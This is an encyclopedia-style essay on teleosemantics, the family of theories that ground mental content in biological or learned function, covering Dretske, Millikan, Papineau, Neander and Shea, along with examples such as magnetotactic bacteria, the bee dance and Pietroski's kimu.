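# Teleosemantics: defining belief and meaning by the function that representations serve

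## Aboutness, error and biological function

Teleosemantics is the claim that a state is about something because it has the function of tracking that thing. In its strictest version, a state without the function of accurately reflecting something is not a belief, even if it is useful to the creature that has it.

Teleosemantics is a family of theories whose name joins *telos*, the Greek word for an end or purpose, to semantics, the study of meaning. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published an early version in 1984, and Fred Dretske followed in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), these theories share the idea that the standards by which a mental state counts as correct or incorrect derive from standards of functioning, of the sort that biologists apply to organs. Outside academic philosophy, the AI alignment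 researcher Abram Demski (2023) applied the idea to symbols of every kind in *Teleosemantics!*, an informal forum post about his conversion to the view, writing that a symbol means whatever it "has been optimized to accurately reflect".

### What it is for a state to be about something

A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a desire for chocolate is directed at chocolate. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a term that Franz Brentano revived in 1874 and that has no special connection with intending to do things. A state or symbol with this property is a representation. It stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. Its content is what it is about, which for a belief is the condition under which the belief is true.

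The sun can shine on a garden only if both exist, but a child can love Santa Claus even though he does not exist. Roderick Chisholm argued in 1957 that aboutness therefore cannot be a physical relation between a thinker and an object. One reply is that thoughts about things that do not exist are built from thoughts about things that do, so that the concept of a unicorn draws on concepts of horses and horns. This reply has well-known difficulties, but it usefully narrows the problem to the simplest representations, from which the others would get their content.

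A road sign warns of a bend because the people who put it up meant it to, and because drivers understand it. Its aboutness comes from their minds, and philosophers call this derived intentionality. Original intentionality is aboutness that does not come from another mind's aboutness. If anything is about anything, some intentionality must be original, and teleosemantics is mainly a theory of this original kind. Supporters of the theory, as well as its critics, disagree about which states have it. The explanation may use only ingredients that are not themselves about anything, since otherwise it would assume what it is meant to explain.

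An example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* helps to separate three easily confused questions. Someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. Why does the resulting brain state count as a representation, when many bodily states do not? Why does the viewer apply the representation to the paper and not to the lamp post behind it? And why does the representation have the content *cat*, so that it fits all cats and nothing else? Robert Cummins calls the thing to which a representation is applied its target. Here the target is paper but the content is *cat*, so the viewer misrepresents the paper. Without the distinction between target and content, people could argue at length about whether the viewer's state "represents" paper or a cat.

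Most work on teleological theories concerns content, but the strict claim about belief first sets a condition that a state must meet to be a belief at all, whatever its content.

In this literature, the main test of a theory of content is whether it allows for misrepresentation. A state is a belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a day without sun. An account of content on which no state could be wrong therefore fails to describe representation, and several natural accounts fail in this way.

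### Why correlation is not enough

The obvious place to start is correlation. A town map lets its owner work out where the streets are, and perhaps that is all there is to the map's being about the town. Information theory has an exact measure for this. Let X be the map, which might have come out in various ways, and Y the layout of the streets, which might also have been various ways. The mutual information between them is

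I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of a possible map x and a possible layout y. The quantity is zero when the two are independent, and it grows as each becomes a better guide to the other. Exchanging X and Y leaves the formula as it was. Suppose the town might have had any of four layouts, all equally likely, and that a faultless surveyor would have drawn a different map for each. Seeing the map then removes two bits of uncertainty about the streets, and walking the streets removes two bits of uncertainty about the map. But the map is about the town, and the town is not about the map. Demski takes this asymmetry as one of the chief attractions of teleosemantics. No measure of how well two things match can produce it, because matching goes both ways.

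His own explanation is that somebody or something adjusted the map to fit the town, rather than the other way round. He admits that this may need refinement, since one can improve a fit by changing either side. The refinement matters because builders adjust a building to fit an architect's drawing, yet the drawing is still about the building. The direction of adjustment therefore separates states that are supposed to match the world, such as beliefs and reports, from states that the world is supposed to be made to match, such as plans and desires. This is the distinction a theory of belief needs, but it does not separate representations from everything else.

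Causation, unlike correlation, runs one way. The position of the streets caused the lines on the map, not the reverse. On the crude causal theory, a representation is about whatever causes representations of its type. This accounts for the asymmetry but not for error. Cats cause the viewer's cat-representation, but on that windy day crumpled paper caused it too, so paper becomes part of the content. The state then means *cat or crumpled paper*, and the viewer, who was looking at crumpled paper, made no mistake. If a small fox at dusk also caused the state, the content would include foxes as well. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the unwanted "or" in the content. The problem is somewhat wider than error. If one man's talk about his childhood dog reminds another of his childhood cat, dog-talk has caused a thought about a cat without anyone making a mistake, yet the crude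 theory implies that the thought means *cat or talk of dogs*.

Making the correlation stricter does not help. Dretske used a relation he called indication, in which one event indicates a state of affairs only if, given the event and certain background conditions, the probability of that state of affairs is one. Whatever indicates rain in this sense occurs only when there is rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske himself concluded that indication cannot be the same thing as representation, because nothing can indicate falsely.

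A more promising repair counts only the causes that operate under good conditions. The content of the state is then whatever produces it in daylight, at close range, in an attentive viewer. The account still has to specify which conditions are good. If they are the conditions under which the viewer recognises cats correctly, the account assumes the content it was meant to explain. If they are the conditions under which the viewer's visual system works as it should, the account relies on function. Justin Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, reports the philosopher Karen Neander's observation that the main rivals of teleosemantics, including Fodor's, all rely at some point on an idea of "proper", "normal" or "optimal" functioning. This suggests that most naturalistic theorists need an account of function anyway, though it does not show that function fixes content.

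### The regress of map-readers

People who write about belief often compare it with a map and its subject with the territory. This comparison is circular as an explanation of aboutness, though it is useful in other ways and Demski goes on using it. A paper map is about a town because a cartographer drew it and walkers read it, and they can do so only because they already have beliefs about the map and the town. If a belief is a map in the head, something in the head must read it. That inner reader would need beliefs too, which would be further maps that need readers. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the homunculus fallacy, after the little man whom the explanation places inside the head. The comparison uses the derived intentionality of maps to explain beliefs, whose intentionality is supposed to be original.

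Demski has several objections to the reply that the correspondence between map and town exists whether or not anyone reads the map. He holds that probabilistic information exists only relative to a viewpoint, and that the same goes for any division of the world into pieces for the map to line up with. Someone who takes probabilities to be objective features of an environment can reject the claim about information. Demski's stronger objection is that good matches are easy to find. The cracks in a ceiling may closely match the channels of a river delta without being about the delta.

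False belief raises a different problem for correspondence. Demski imagines a blindfolded person in Paris who believes she is in London and is wrong about every detail of her surroundings. Her beliefs fit the streets around her badly but are still about where she is. A defender of correspondence can reply that her years of accurate belief determine how to interpret her present mistakes. Demski finds this reasonable and doubts only that past accuracy must always outweigh present error, so the case is perhaps inconclusive. He adds the example of a love letter that someone writes across a map because they have no blank paper. A theory that looks for the best overall fit has to interpret the whole sheet at once, whereas a theory that bases meaning on what each mark was for can interpret the letter and the map separately.

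Demski wants to replace the ordinary map with something like a map that draws itself, so that the process that produces the meaning is part of the picture and no outside reader is needed. Optimization is supposed to make this possible, but it removes the need for a reader only if its purpose doesn't have to be in anyone's mind. If optimization means that a person wants an accurate map and corrects the drawing until she has one, her wanting is itself about something and the regress starts again. Garson states the same requirement for the biological versions, since functions that depended on anyone's goals or interests could not explain representation without circularity.

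### A heart that cannot pump

Biology seems to offer purposes of the right kind. A heart is for pumping blood even when it can no longer pump, which is why it makes sense to call such a heart diseased. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, likens representations that are false, or about things that do not exist, to things that fail to achieve their purposes. If a belief has the function of fitting some state of affairs, it can fail to fit and still have that function, like the heart that cannot pump.

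The parallel is useful only if a thing's function does not depend on what it now does or on what things like it usually do. A broken can opener is still a can opener, and Millikan remarks that the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. Cummins's work on how scientists explain the capacities of complicated systems provides a respectable notion of function that does concern present activity. In his sense, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the whole that the scientist has chosen to explain. Clouds, for example, have the function of producing rain within the water cycle. But clouds are not for producing rain, and a cloud that produces none has not malfunctioned. Millikan points out in *Biofunctions* that a disposition shows itself whenever its conditions are met, so if functions were dispositions, nothing could have a function without the ability to perform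 it.

The notion that most teleosemanticists use looks to the past. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Larry Wright's 1973 article with turning the whole debate in this direction, and regards much of the later literature as refinement of Wright's idea. Wright's analysis has two clauses. The function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

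In Wright's formula, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts, for example, are there because they circulate blood, and circulation is a consequence of there being hearts. Wright left the "does" without a tense because he meant the formula to hold for tools as well as organs, and even for the biology of someone who believes in special creation.

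The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text criticizes both clauses of Wright's analysis. If the function must be an actual consequence, it is unclear how a heart that cannot pump can still have pumping as its function. The "because" clause counts too many things as functions. Suppose a man grabs an electrified pole and the current running through him prevents him from letting go. The current is a consequence of his grip, and the grip is there because it lets the current through. The analysis therefore implies, absurdly, that the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him. Wright conceded the point in 2010 and added a requirement that the consequence be a "virtue", which for organisms means that it is adaptive.

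Others dropped the first clause and said more about the kind of history that gives a thing its function. On the selected-effects theory, a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured things of its type. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) gives the best-known definition for physiology. An item in an organism has the proper function of doing whatever earlier items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and thereby caused natural selection to favour the genotype that the item expresses. (Inclusive fitness counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives as well as its own offspring.) The thumping noise that hearts make did nothing to spread the genes for hearts, so it is a side effect. The electrified grip has no function either, because it has no ancestors and no genotype.

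Millikan's definition is more general, because she wants it to apply to words, customs and tools. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and exists partly because they performed it. It can also have one if it is the product of a device that has the function itself and normally performs it by making such things, in which case the product's function is derived. Copying alone is too weak a condition, since every stage of a repeating cycle helps to bring about its own recurrence. Millikan therefore also requires that the lineage survived because the trait correlated with the effect, in competition with actual items that lacked the trait. She insists that her analysis has nothing in common with Wright's, whose "because" did not refer to the past, so the usual account of steady refinement from Wright onwards is somewhat simpler than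 the participants would accept.

Past selection also explains how a thing's effect can be the reason the thing is there. Garson reports that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. The deterrence that explains today's stripes happened in the past, when stripes kept flies off earlier zebras and striped zebras left more offspring. Past selection explains malfunction in the same way. A heart's function depends on its history, but its ability to pump depends on its present condition, so a heart that cannot pump can still have the function of pumping.

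An old objection is that "function" cannot mean anything about natural selection, because William Harvey knew the heart's function two centuries before anyone had heard of selection. Millikan agrees that selection is not what people have in mind when they talk about functions. She rejects conceptual analysis and offers a theoretical definition, like the identification of water with H₂O. Neander thinks the theory can be defended as an analysis of what biologists mean. Their disagreement matters little for teleosemantics, because both make function depend on history. Both therefore imply that a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, assembled by accident a moment ago, would have no functions. Some philosophers have looked for a notion of function without history for that reason.

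### Which selection, and how recent

David Buller gives a standard formulation on which a trait has a function if it was selected for, because of the relevant effect, "at some point in evolutionary history". Taken literally, this assigns too many functions. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors for flight, but the penguin's flippers are not for flying. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) treat the human appendix as a similar case, describing it as a relic that once housed bacteria for digesting cellulose and no longer helps anyone.

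Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed the repair called the modern history theory, on which only recent selection gives a trait its function. Hearts keep their function on this theory, even though every living human has one, because harmful mutations keep arising and selection keeps removing them. There may be periods, however, when no variants arise for selection to act on. Peter Schwartz adds that a trait keeps its function through such periods as long as it remains useful.

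Another worry is that the theory is circular, because it assigns functions to organs according to their type, and biologists classify organs partly by function. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg reply that one can identify an organ's function without knowing it beforehand. They propose tracing the lineage by inheritance alone, dividing it where selection for a given effect began or ended, and inferring the function from the segment that contains the present organ.

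Genetic evolution explains little of the content of most human beliefs. It may have given the visual system its functions, but representing income tax gave no ancestor a reproductive advantage. Garson, in *Function, selection, and construction in the brain*, observes that the brain structures that support reading have functions too new for evolution to have supplied. If selection is to explain the content of learned concepts, some selection has to happen within a lifetime or a culture. Teleosemanticists have suggested several such processes. Millikan allows for the selection of ideas and practices that people copy from one another. Papineau appeals to learning, and Dretske to conditioning, in which reward gives an inner state control over a movement because of what that state indicates. Garson adds neural selection, in which some neurons or connections outlast others because of what they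 do.

Neurons do not have offspring, so neural selection does not satisfy a definition of function that requires copying. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) therefore widens the definition so that a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its being reproduced, or merely retained, more than its rivals in a population. On this view, when an infant learns which cry brings its father, the cry acquires a function. One objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet it would be silly to conclude that hardness has the function of resisting erosion, or that a rock that erodes has malfunctioned. Garson first answered that the rocks are not a population, since one rock's erosion does not affect another's. Critics replied with rocks that grind against each other in a rockfall or a tumbler, and Garson now accepts that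 one version of the criticism calls for a substantive revision. He also notes that the older theory faces a similar problem, since clay crystals can probably undergo a sort of natural selection, including copying, and no one thinks they have functions.

A more conservative option is to drop the extension and use Millikan's derived functions. A learned connection then gets its function from the mechanism that made it, whose own function is to make connections of that sort. This covers a good deal of learning without giving functions to the rocks. The two approaches can give different results. In Garson's example, the brain's reward system evolved to pursue things like food and sex, but in an addict it has learned to pursue cocaine to the exclusion of both. If learning counts as selection in its own right, the system has two conflicting functions, a result Garson welcomes as interesting. There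 is no agreed way to draw the boundary, which matters for a theory of belief because most human beliefs involve learned concepts.

### Norms that prescribe nothing

When writers on function say that a heart is "supposed to" pump, or that function is "normative", they usually mean only that malfunction is possible. Millikan calls a norm any measure from which things can actually depart, and she chose the word "proper" for its Latin sense, *proprius*, one's own. A deaf ear departs from the measure set by the history of ears, but this doesn't imply that the ear or its owner has done anything wrong.

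Teleosemanticists deliberately treat the norms of function and of content as descriptive. David Hume warned against deriving statements about what ought to be from statements about what is, and anyone who derived real obligations from natural selection would have to answer his objection. So the claim that a belief has the function of fitting the facts does not imply that anyone ought to believe what is true, or that false beliefs are bad for the people who hold them. It also does not imply that evolution had aims. Some defenders refer to "Mother Nature" and her purposes, but such talk is best read as metaphor.

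The theory requires a fact about what each belief-forming mechanism is for, independent of what anyone thinks about it. It also implies that two creatures alike in every present physical respect can differ in what their states are about if their histories differ. A theorist must then explain how falsehood is related to malfunction, since the two are not the same. The person who mistook the crumpled paper for a cat may have excellent eyesight. Millikan allows that a thing can fail to perform its function without being defective, because the conditions that helped its ancestors succeed are missing. A glimpse from the corner of the eye, in poor light, might be a failure of that kind. But a heart's function is to pump, which is something it does, and believing that there is a cat in the street does not put one there. Whatever the belief's function is, the cat must enter into it in some way other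 than as the belief's effect.

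## How function settles what a state is about

Teleosemanticists disagree about how a cat is involved in the function of the belief that there is a cat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau argue that, because functions are effects, a theory of content must be based on a representation's effects, not its causes. On this view, the cat matters because the behaviour that the belief guides succeeds only if there is a cat. Fred Dretske and Karen Neander focus instead on what a state indicates or responds to, so they have to explain how a function can concern an input. Nicholas Shea uses elements of both approaches.

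All of these theories need to distinguish false representations from things that are not representations at all. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, points out that something can fail to be a true representation in either way. If a theory described only the relation between thinker and world that holds when the thinker is right, the absence of that relation would not settle whether the thinker had a false representation or none. A theory that appeals to function can add what relation a state is supposed to have to the world, whether or not the state has it.

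### Dretske: the function of indicating

In Dretske's strict sense, one thing indicates another only if it guarantees it, but the guarantee can depend on local conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If squirrels began to ring them too, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor. Error is possible because a thing can have the function of indicating something and fail to perform it. Dretske's rule is roughly that a state R represents C if some process recruited R to cause a movement because R indicated C.

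To apply the rule, one first identifies the process that recruited the state, which may be natural selection or learning. The state's content is the fact it indicated at that time that explains why the process gave the state control over the movement. The state can be wrong later, or in places where it no longer guarantees that fact.

Dretske applied this idea to bacteria that contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the Northern Hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that follows it north also swims down, into sediment with little oxygen. Oxygen-rich water is deadly to the bacteria in Dretske's example, so selection plausibly favoured the magnets because their alignment indicated the way to oxygen-poor water. Even a creature this simple seems able to make a mistake. If someone holds a bar magnet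 nearby, the bacterium lines up with that instead, swims upwards and dies.

Dretske was not satisfied with this result. The magnets indicated oxygen-poor water only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, so if selection favoured them for indicating the water, it also favoured them for indicating the field. One can therefore say that their function is to indicate the local field, in which case the bar magnet causes no error, because the local field does point where the magnets point. The rule does not determine which description is correct.

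(The biology is also less tidy than the example. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), a news report, describes south-seeking bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere, where following the field south should lead upwards. The argument needs only a possible creature that works as Dretske supposed.)

Dretske first tried to solve this problem by restricting determinate content to creatures that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If a creature can learn to recognise food by sight, then by smell, then by the sound of a tin, no fixed list of nearby stimuli can replace food as what its state indicates. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies and stops learning. The restriction also seems to deny content to innate perceptual states. By 1988 Dretske required learning only for the kind of content that explains behaviour, not for content in general, which left the problem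 unsolved for innate senses.

Indication itself raises two further difficulties. If R must guarantee C during recruitment, then R can never occur without C in that period, and Jerry Fodor doubts that real learning or evolution is so free of error. Millikan objects that no mechanism has the job of producing a correlation. Her visual system, for example, cannot have the function of ensuring that other people's visual systems go into their "red" states only when something is red. On her view, the correlation is a by-product of many systems doing their jobs, much as the heart's noise is a by-product of pumping blood.

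### Millikan: what the consumer needs

In Millikan's theory, each representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which uses it. When a beaver splashes its tail to warn of danger, the splashing beaver is the producer and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer might be part of the visual system and the consumer a system that controls movement. Millikan holds that a representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its function in the normal way.

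The honeybee's dance is a convenient example because we can observe both the dancer and the bees that respond. A forager that has found food returns to the hive and makes straight, waggling runs on the vertical comb. The angle between the run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the run is longer when the food is further away. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) note that the bees share evolutionary interests because they belong to one colony. They say this is why making the dance and responding to it could evolve together.

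The consumers here are the mechanisms in the watching bees that turn a dance into a flight, and their function is to get the bees to food. To find a dance's content, we ask what explains the success of the past flights that led selection to preserve these mechanisms. Any explanation has to mention that there was food at the place that matched the dance. So a run at 40 degrees to the right of vertical means that there is food 40 degrees to the right of the sun, at the distance that goes with the length of the run. If a gardener has since cut down the flowers, the dance is false, even though the dancer and the watchers are working properly.

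Those past flights also needed air and gravity, but the dance is not about either. Millikan excludes such background conditions by counting only what varies with the representations according to the matching rule, as the position of the food varies with the dance.

Millikan writes "Normal" with a capital N to mark a technical sense. A Normal condition is part of the explanation of how things of a given type performed their function on the occasions that led selection to favour them. For a heart, a supply of oxygenated blood is one such condition. Normal conditions may be rare. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of sperm. Nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, but fertilization is their function, and finding an egg is part of any explanation of how sperm have performed it. Statistics would also do little to fix content because so many circumstances are usual.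 The course notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* use the example of a red face, which can be a sign of sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment.

A consumer can also succeed by luck. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, borrows Millikan's example of a chameleon whose skin has failed to match its surroundings, until a passer-by feels sorry for it and moves it to a surface that it does match. The mechanism that changes its colour has achieved its end, but not in the Normal way. Similarly, bees that follow a false dance may get food from other flowers they come across on the way, but the dance is still false.

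Under Millikan's rule, the alignment of the magnets in the magnetic bacteria has a definite content, namely that oxygen-poor water lies in that direction. The consumer is whatever propels the cell, and its function is to get the cell to oxygen-poor water. It has done this in the Normal way only when such water lay in the direction of alignment, so the bar magnet causes an error. Millikan also avoids Dretske's difficulty about guarantees, because the match between state and world only had to hold often enough to explain why the consumers did well.

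### Papineau: from desires to beliefs

Papineau sets out a similar theory as a schema. Suppose a consumer has the biological purpose of achieving an end E, and responds to a representation R with behaviour B. R then represents the condition C that ensures B will bring about E. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Looking up is useful if an eagle is coming, so the eagle call represents that an eagle is coming. Papineau holds that it would represent this even if most eagle calls were false alarms about clouds and aeroplanes. Looking up at a cloud is wasted effort, and the benefits that explain why the monkeys have the call all come from occasions when there was a real eagle.

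The schema also offers a way out of the regress of map-readers. A monkey interprets the eagle call by looking up. It doesn't have to think that an eagle is coming, a thought whose content would also need explaining.

The same human belief can lead to different actions, depending on what the person wants. Someone who believes that there is food in the fridge may go to the fridge, or may stay out of the kitchen because of a diet. Papineau therefore starts with desires. On his account, the content of a desire is the effect that it has the biological purpose of producing, meaning the effect for which past selection favoured the desire or the ability to form desires of that type. The truth condition of a belief is then the condition that ensures that actions based on the belief satisfy the desires behind them. If a belief and a desire for food together send someone to the fridge, and going there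 will satisfy the desire only if there is food in it, then the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

Papineau uses Neander's notion of a specific function to explain why desires don't all have survival and reproduction as their content, even though these are why selection favours anything. A component's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when one analyses the system just far enough for that component to appear as a single part. A heart's specific function is to pump, which it can do even if faulty lungs keep oxygen from reaching the tissues. Similarly, a desire for water fulfils its specific function once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach makes the water useless.

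He explains lucky success in the same way. A thirsty monkey sets off towards a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way. Its thirst has achieved its end, but the belief has not fulfilled its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

The theory is less convincing about some ordinary desires. Wanting it to rain tomorrow doesn't make it rain, so selection can't have favoured that desire for producing rain. A desire to smoke does help to produce smoking, but selection wouldn't favour a desire for that effect. Selection may have favoured the desire for sex because it led to babies or to a bond between parents, but many people want sex without wanting either.

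### Neander: what the senses have the function of responding to

Neander accepts that functions are effects but argues that a system can still have the function of responding to an input. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something, and selection can favour a disposition to respond as easily as any other. Her rule for sensory and perceptual states is that a state represents C if the system that produces it has the function of producing it in response to C.

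Suppose that someone looks at a ripe tomato. The red surface reflects light, the light stimulates the retina, and the visual system goes into a certain state. If selection favoured visual systems partly for their disposition to go into this state in response to red, the state represents red. But selection also favoured a response to the reflected light, without which there would be no response to the surface. Neander therefore adds a clause about means and ends. Where C is the distant cause and Prox-C a nearer one, the state represents C and not Prox-C if

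1. selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to C, and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing the state in response to Prox-C, this was because responding to Prox-C was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The visual system responds to surfaces by responding to light, not the other way round. So the state represents the red surface. It is false whenever the system produces it in response to something that is not red, as can happen with red-green colour blindness, colour contrast illusions or odd lighting. Neander does not need the kind of guarantee Dretske required, and she does not have to identify good conditions in which the state is reliable.

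Her rule gives a different result for the bacteria, if it applies to anything so simple. The magnets turn in response to the field immediately around them, which normally comes from the Earth. Oxygen-poor water does not turn them, so selection cannot have favoured a disposition to respond to it. Under the means-and-ends clause, the alignment arguably represents the direction of the Earth's field. The bar magnet still causes an error, but the error is about north rather than oxygen.

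### Shea: exploiting a relation

In a 2007 paper, Shea answered the argument from effects by accepting that functions are effects and adding a separate requirement about information. He developed this into a full theory in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. The theory begins with a task function, which is roughly an outcome that a system produces in response to a range of inputs and in varied circumstances, and that some process has stabilized because of its consequences. The process may be natural selection or learning from feedback, or the outcome may simply have helped the organism to persist. The system performs the task by exploiting relations between its inner states and the world. An inner state's content is the condition whose relation to that state directly explains how the system succeeds.

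Such a relation may be a correlation, in which the occurrence of a state changes the probability of some condition, or a structural correspondence, in which relations among inner states match relations among things outside. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, had earlier examined structural correspondence in the work of Millikan, who includes it in her theory but develops it little.

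The rat hippocampus provides examples of both. Some of its cells each fire when the rat is in a particular place, which is a correlation. Cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate one another, so relations among the cells match relations among the places. Suppose the task function is getting to food, and the rat chooses its route by activating these cells in sequence before it sets off. The explanation of how it reaches the food then has to mention the places and which of them are close together, so the cells represent the places, and their activating one another represents closeness. If someone has put up a wall overnight, the rat may plan a route that no longer exists, which is misrepresentation.

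The match between the cracks in a ceiling and a river delta gives the cracks no content, because nothing uses it. Shea's requirement that a match be exploited plays the same role here as the consumer does in Millikan's theory, but Shea gives more weight to what goes on inside the system. For Shea, a bacterium that simply swims wherever its magnets point may not produce its outcome robustly enough to have a task function.

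### Where the verdicts part

All these theories base a state's content on how the state came to be useful, which allows it to be wrong now. They differ over which of the steps that made the state useful is its content. Paul Pietroski illustrates the difference with an imaginary creature, the kimu, whose only enemies, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state caused by red things, and a liking for the sight of red. Each morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to enjoy the red sunrise, so they avoid the snorf and the mutation spreads.

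Neander's rule implies that the state represents red, because selection favoured a response to red and the kimu had no sensitivity to snorf. Millikan's rule implies that it represents something like *fewer snorf this way*, which she accepts. Pietroski finds this absurd, because the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them, and a kimu might never have seen a snorf or might be unable to recognise one. Carolyn Price defends Millikan on the ground that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red, but wanting to watch the sunrise is also a good enough reason.

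Papineau has a better reply, that the story is ambiguous. If the state does nothing except send the kimu uphill, it is natural enough to read it as being about safety. If the kimu have a general visual system that also helps them find apples and avoid blood, the condition that would make all these activities succeed may well be redness. The content then depends on facts about the kimu's psychology that one could investigate. This doesn't settle the matter for the simplest version of the kimu, where intuitions are not much of a guide either way. Neander appeals instead to mainstream theories of vision, which hold that the visual system represents the visible surface features of things before it represents invisible properties. Theories of content based on benefit tend to leave out the visible features altogether.

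John Haugeland describes birds that avoid yellow butterflies, because most of the poisonous butterflies in their environment are yellow. The birds also avoid butterflies with an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, although these are generally edible. Haugeland argues that it makes no biological sense to say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because only the mechanism's normal operation could make yellow its target, and it normally responds to the stripes too. This argument seems too quick, since both Millikan's and Neander's accounts can identify an error. On Millikan's rule, the state presumably represents poisonous prey, so the birds are wrong about every edible striped butterfly. On Neander's, selection favoured the response to yellow, and the response to stripes was an accident of design, so the birds are wrong about the colour.

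These errors are possible only because the birds are right about other butterflies. Mendelovici objects that a representation could be false every time. Some philosophers think that nothing is really coloured. If they are right, colour experience is false in the same way on every occasion, even though it is useful, stable across generations and firmly connected to how surfaces reflect light. Teleosemantics does not allow this. A change of environment can make a state reliably false for a while, but if the state is useful in the new environment, selection will soon give it a new content that makes it true. Marc Artiga, who defends teleosemantics, agrees that it excludes such cases but denies that this is a fault. He may be right about colour, since one can say that colour experience was about reflectance all along. It is still uncomfortable for a theory of content to refute a view about colour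 without any evidence about colour.

### Beyond simple signals

Bees can produce new messages, within limits. A dance at an angle and distance that no bee has ever used still has a content, because the history of the whole system of dances fixes a matching rule that also covers new angles and distances. Mendelovici describes the beaver's splash in similar terms. The place and time of the danger it represents vary with the place and time of the splash, but it always represents danger, so no variation in the splash would make it about the location of elephants.

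Human thought is much less limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a desire to dance round a magnolia tree by bright starlight wearing two carrots for horns and two half cabbages for breasts. Probably no one has ever wanted this. If someone now wants it, the desire has no history of selection and so, on a strict reading of Papineau's theory, no content. The same worry applies to every concept too recent for evolution to have shaped.

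Millikan replies that such states have derived functions, which they get from the devices that produced them. A chameleon may sit on a surface with a pattern that none of its ancestors met. Its new skin pattern isn't copied from any earlier one, but it has the function of matching that surface, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching skin to whatever lies beneath. Likewise, people have mechanisms for forming new concepts. If the function of these mechanisms is to form states that keep track of whatever the learner has to deal with, then a concept of income tax can have the function of keeping track of income tax, even if evolution didn't supply that function directly. A producing device sometimes works in poor conditions, so its product may be unable to perform its derived function, which means that a concept can be confused and still have a function.

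*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a screwdriver that someone picks up to drive a particular screw into a particular piece of wood. The screwdriver inherits that specific function from the person's intention. Millikan claims that conscious intentions also have functions, and that these coincide with their contents, so an intention to drive the screw has the function of getting it driven.

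Derived functions explain the content of new representations better than the content of empty ones, which refer to nothing. Chemists once had a concept of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. The mechanism that produced the concept may have had the function of producing concepts that track kinds of stuff, but this one tracked none, and it is hard to see which kind it was supposed to track. One response is that a theory of reference only has to say, correctly, that the concept refers to nothing. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks a theory of content should also say what phlogiston would have been.

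Others avoid the difficulty by starting with simpler representations. Neander's rule applies only to sensory states, so it doesn't cover the concept of tomorrow, which no future day has caused. In 1986 Dretske hoped to build sophisticated representations from simple ones. Kim Sterelny restricts his theory to innate representations and predicts "appalling difficulties" for a teleological account of ordinary human beliefs and desires. On these views a concept like *unicorn* gets its content from simpler parts. That requires an account of how concepts combine, and Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that hardly any concepts expressed by single words are made of simpler ones. Papineau can also allow some combination, in which concepts get their content from their role in long-established beliefs and desires and then form new beliefs and desires. But it is not clear why the desire about the magnolia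 should be built from parts while the belief about the fridge is not.

### Responsiveness and truth

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object to the whole approach. They agree that selection can produce states that track the environment and guide behaviour, and that such states can fail. Mann and Pain illustrate this with car headlights that come on when a sensor registers that the light has dropped below a threshold. The sensor's state has a function that it may fail to perform. Hutto and Myin consider this only responsiveness. They argue that a belief takes things to be a certain way, and that a state can have the function of guiding responses to something without having the function of "saying that 'things stand thus and so'". They conclude that simple minds have no content, and that content in the full sense depends on social practices.

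Mann and Pain find two demands in this objection. The first is that a state with content should be capable of being true or false. The second is that it should represent its object in a particular way, or under a particular description, which philosophers call intensionality (with an s).

On truth, Mann and Pain reply that Hutto and Myin take teleosemantics to be adding functions to correlations. Smoke correlates with fire, and giving something the function of correlating with fire in the same way might well seem to fall short of giving it a truth condition. Mann and Pain allow that one could reasonably read Dretske and Neander like this, though they note that Neander has defended that position at length. Millikan's theory starts instead from the fact that the dance and the watching bees' response to it evolved together. This shared history determines a rule matching each dance to the place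 where the food should be, so a dance that matches no food is wrong. No such rule applies to smoke. People can misread it, but the smoke itself is not wrong when it comes from something other than fire.

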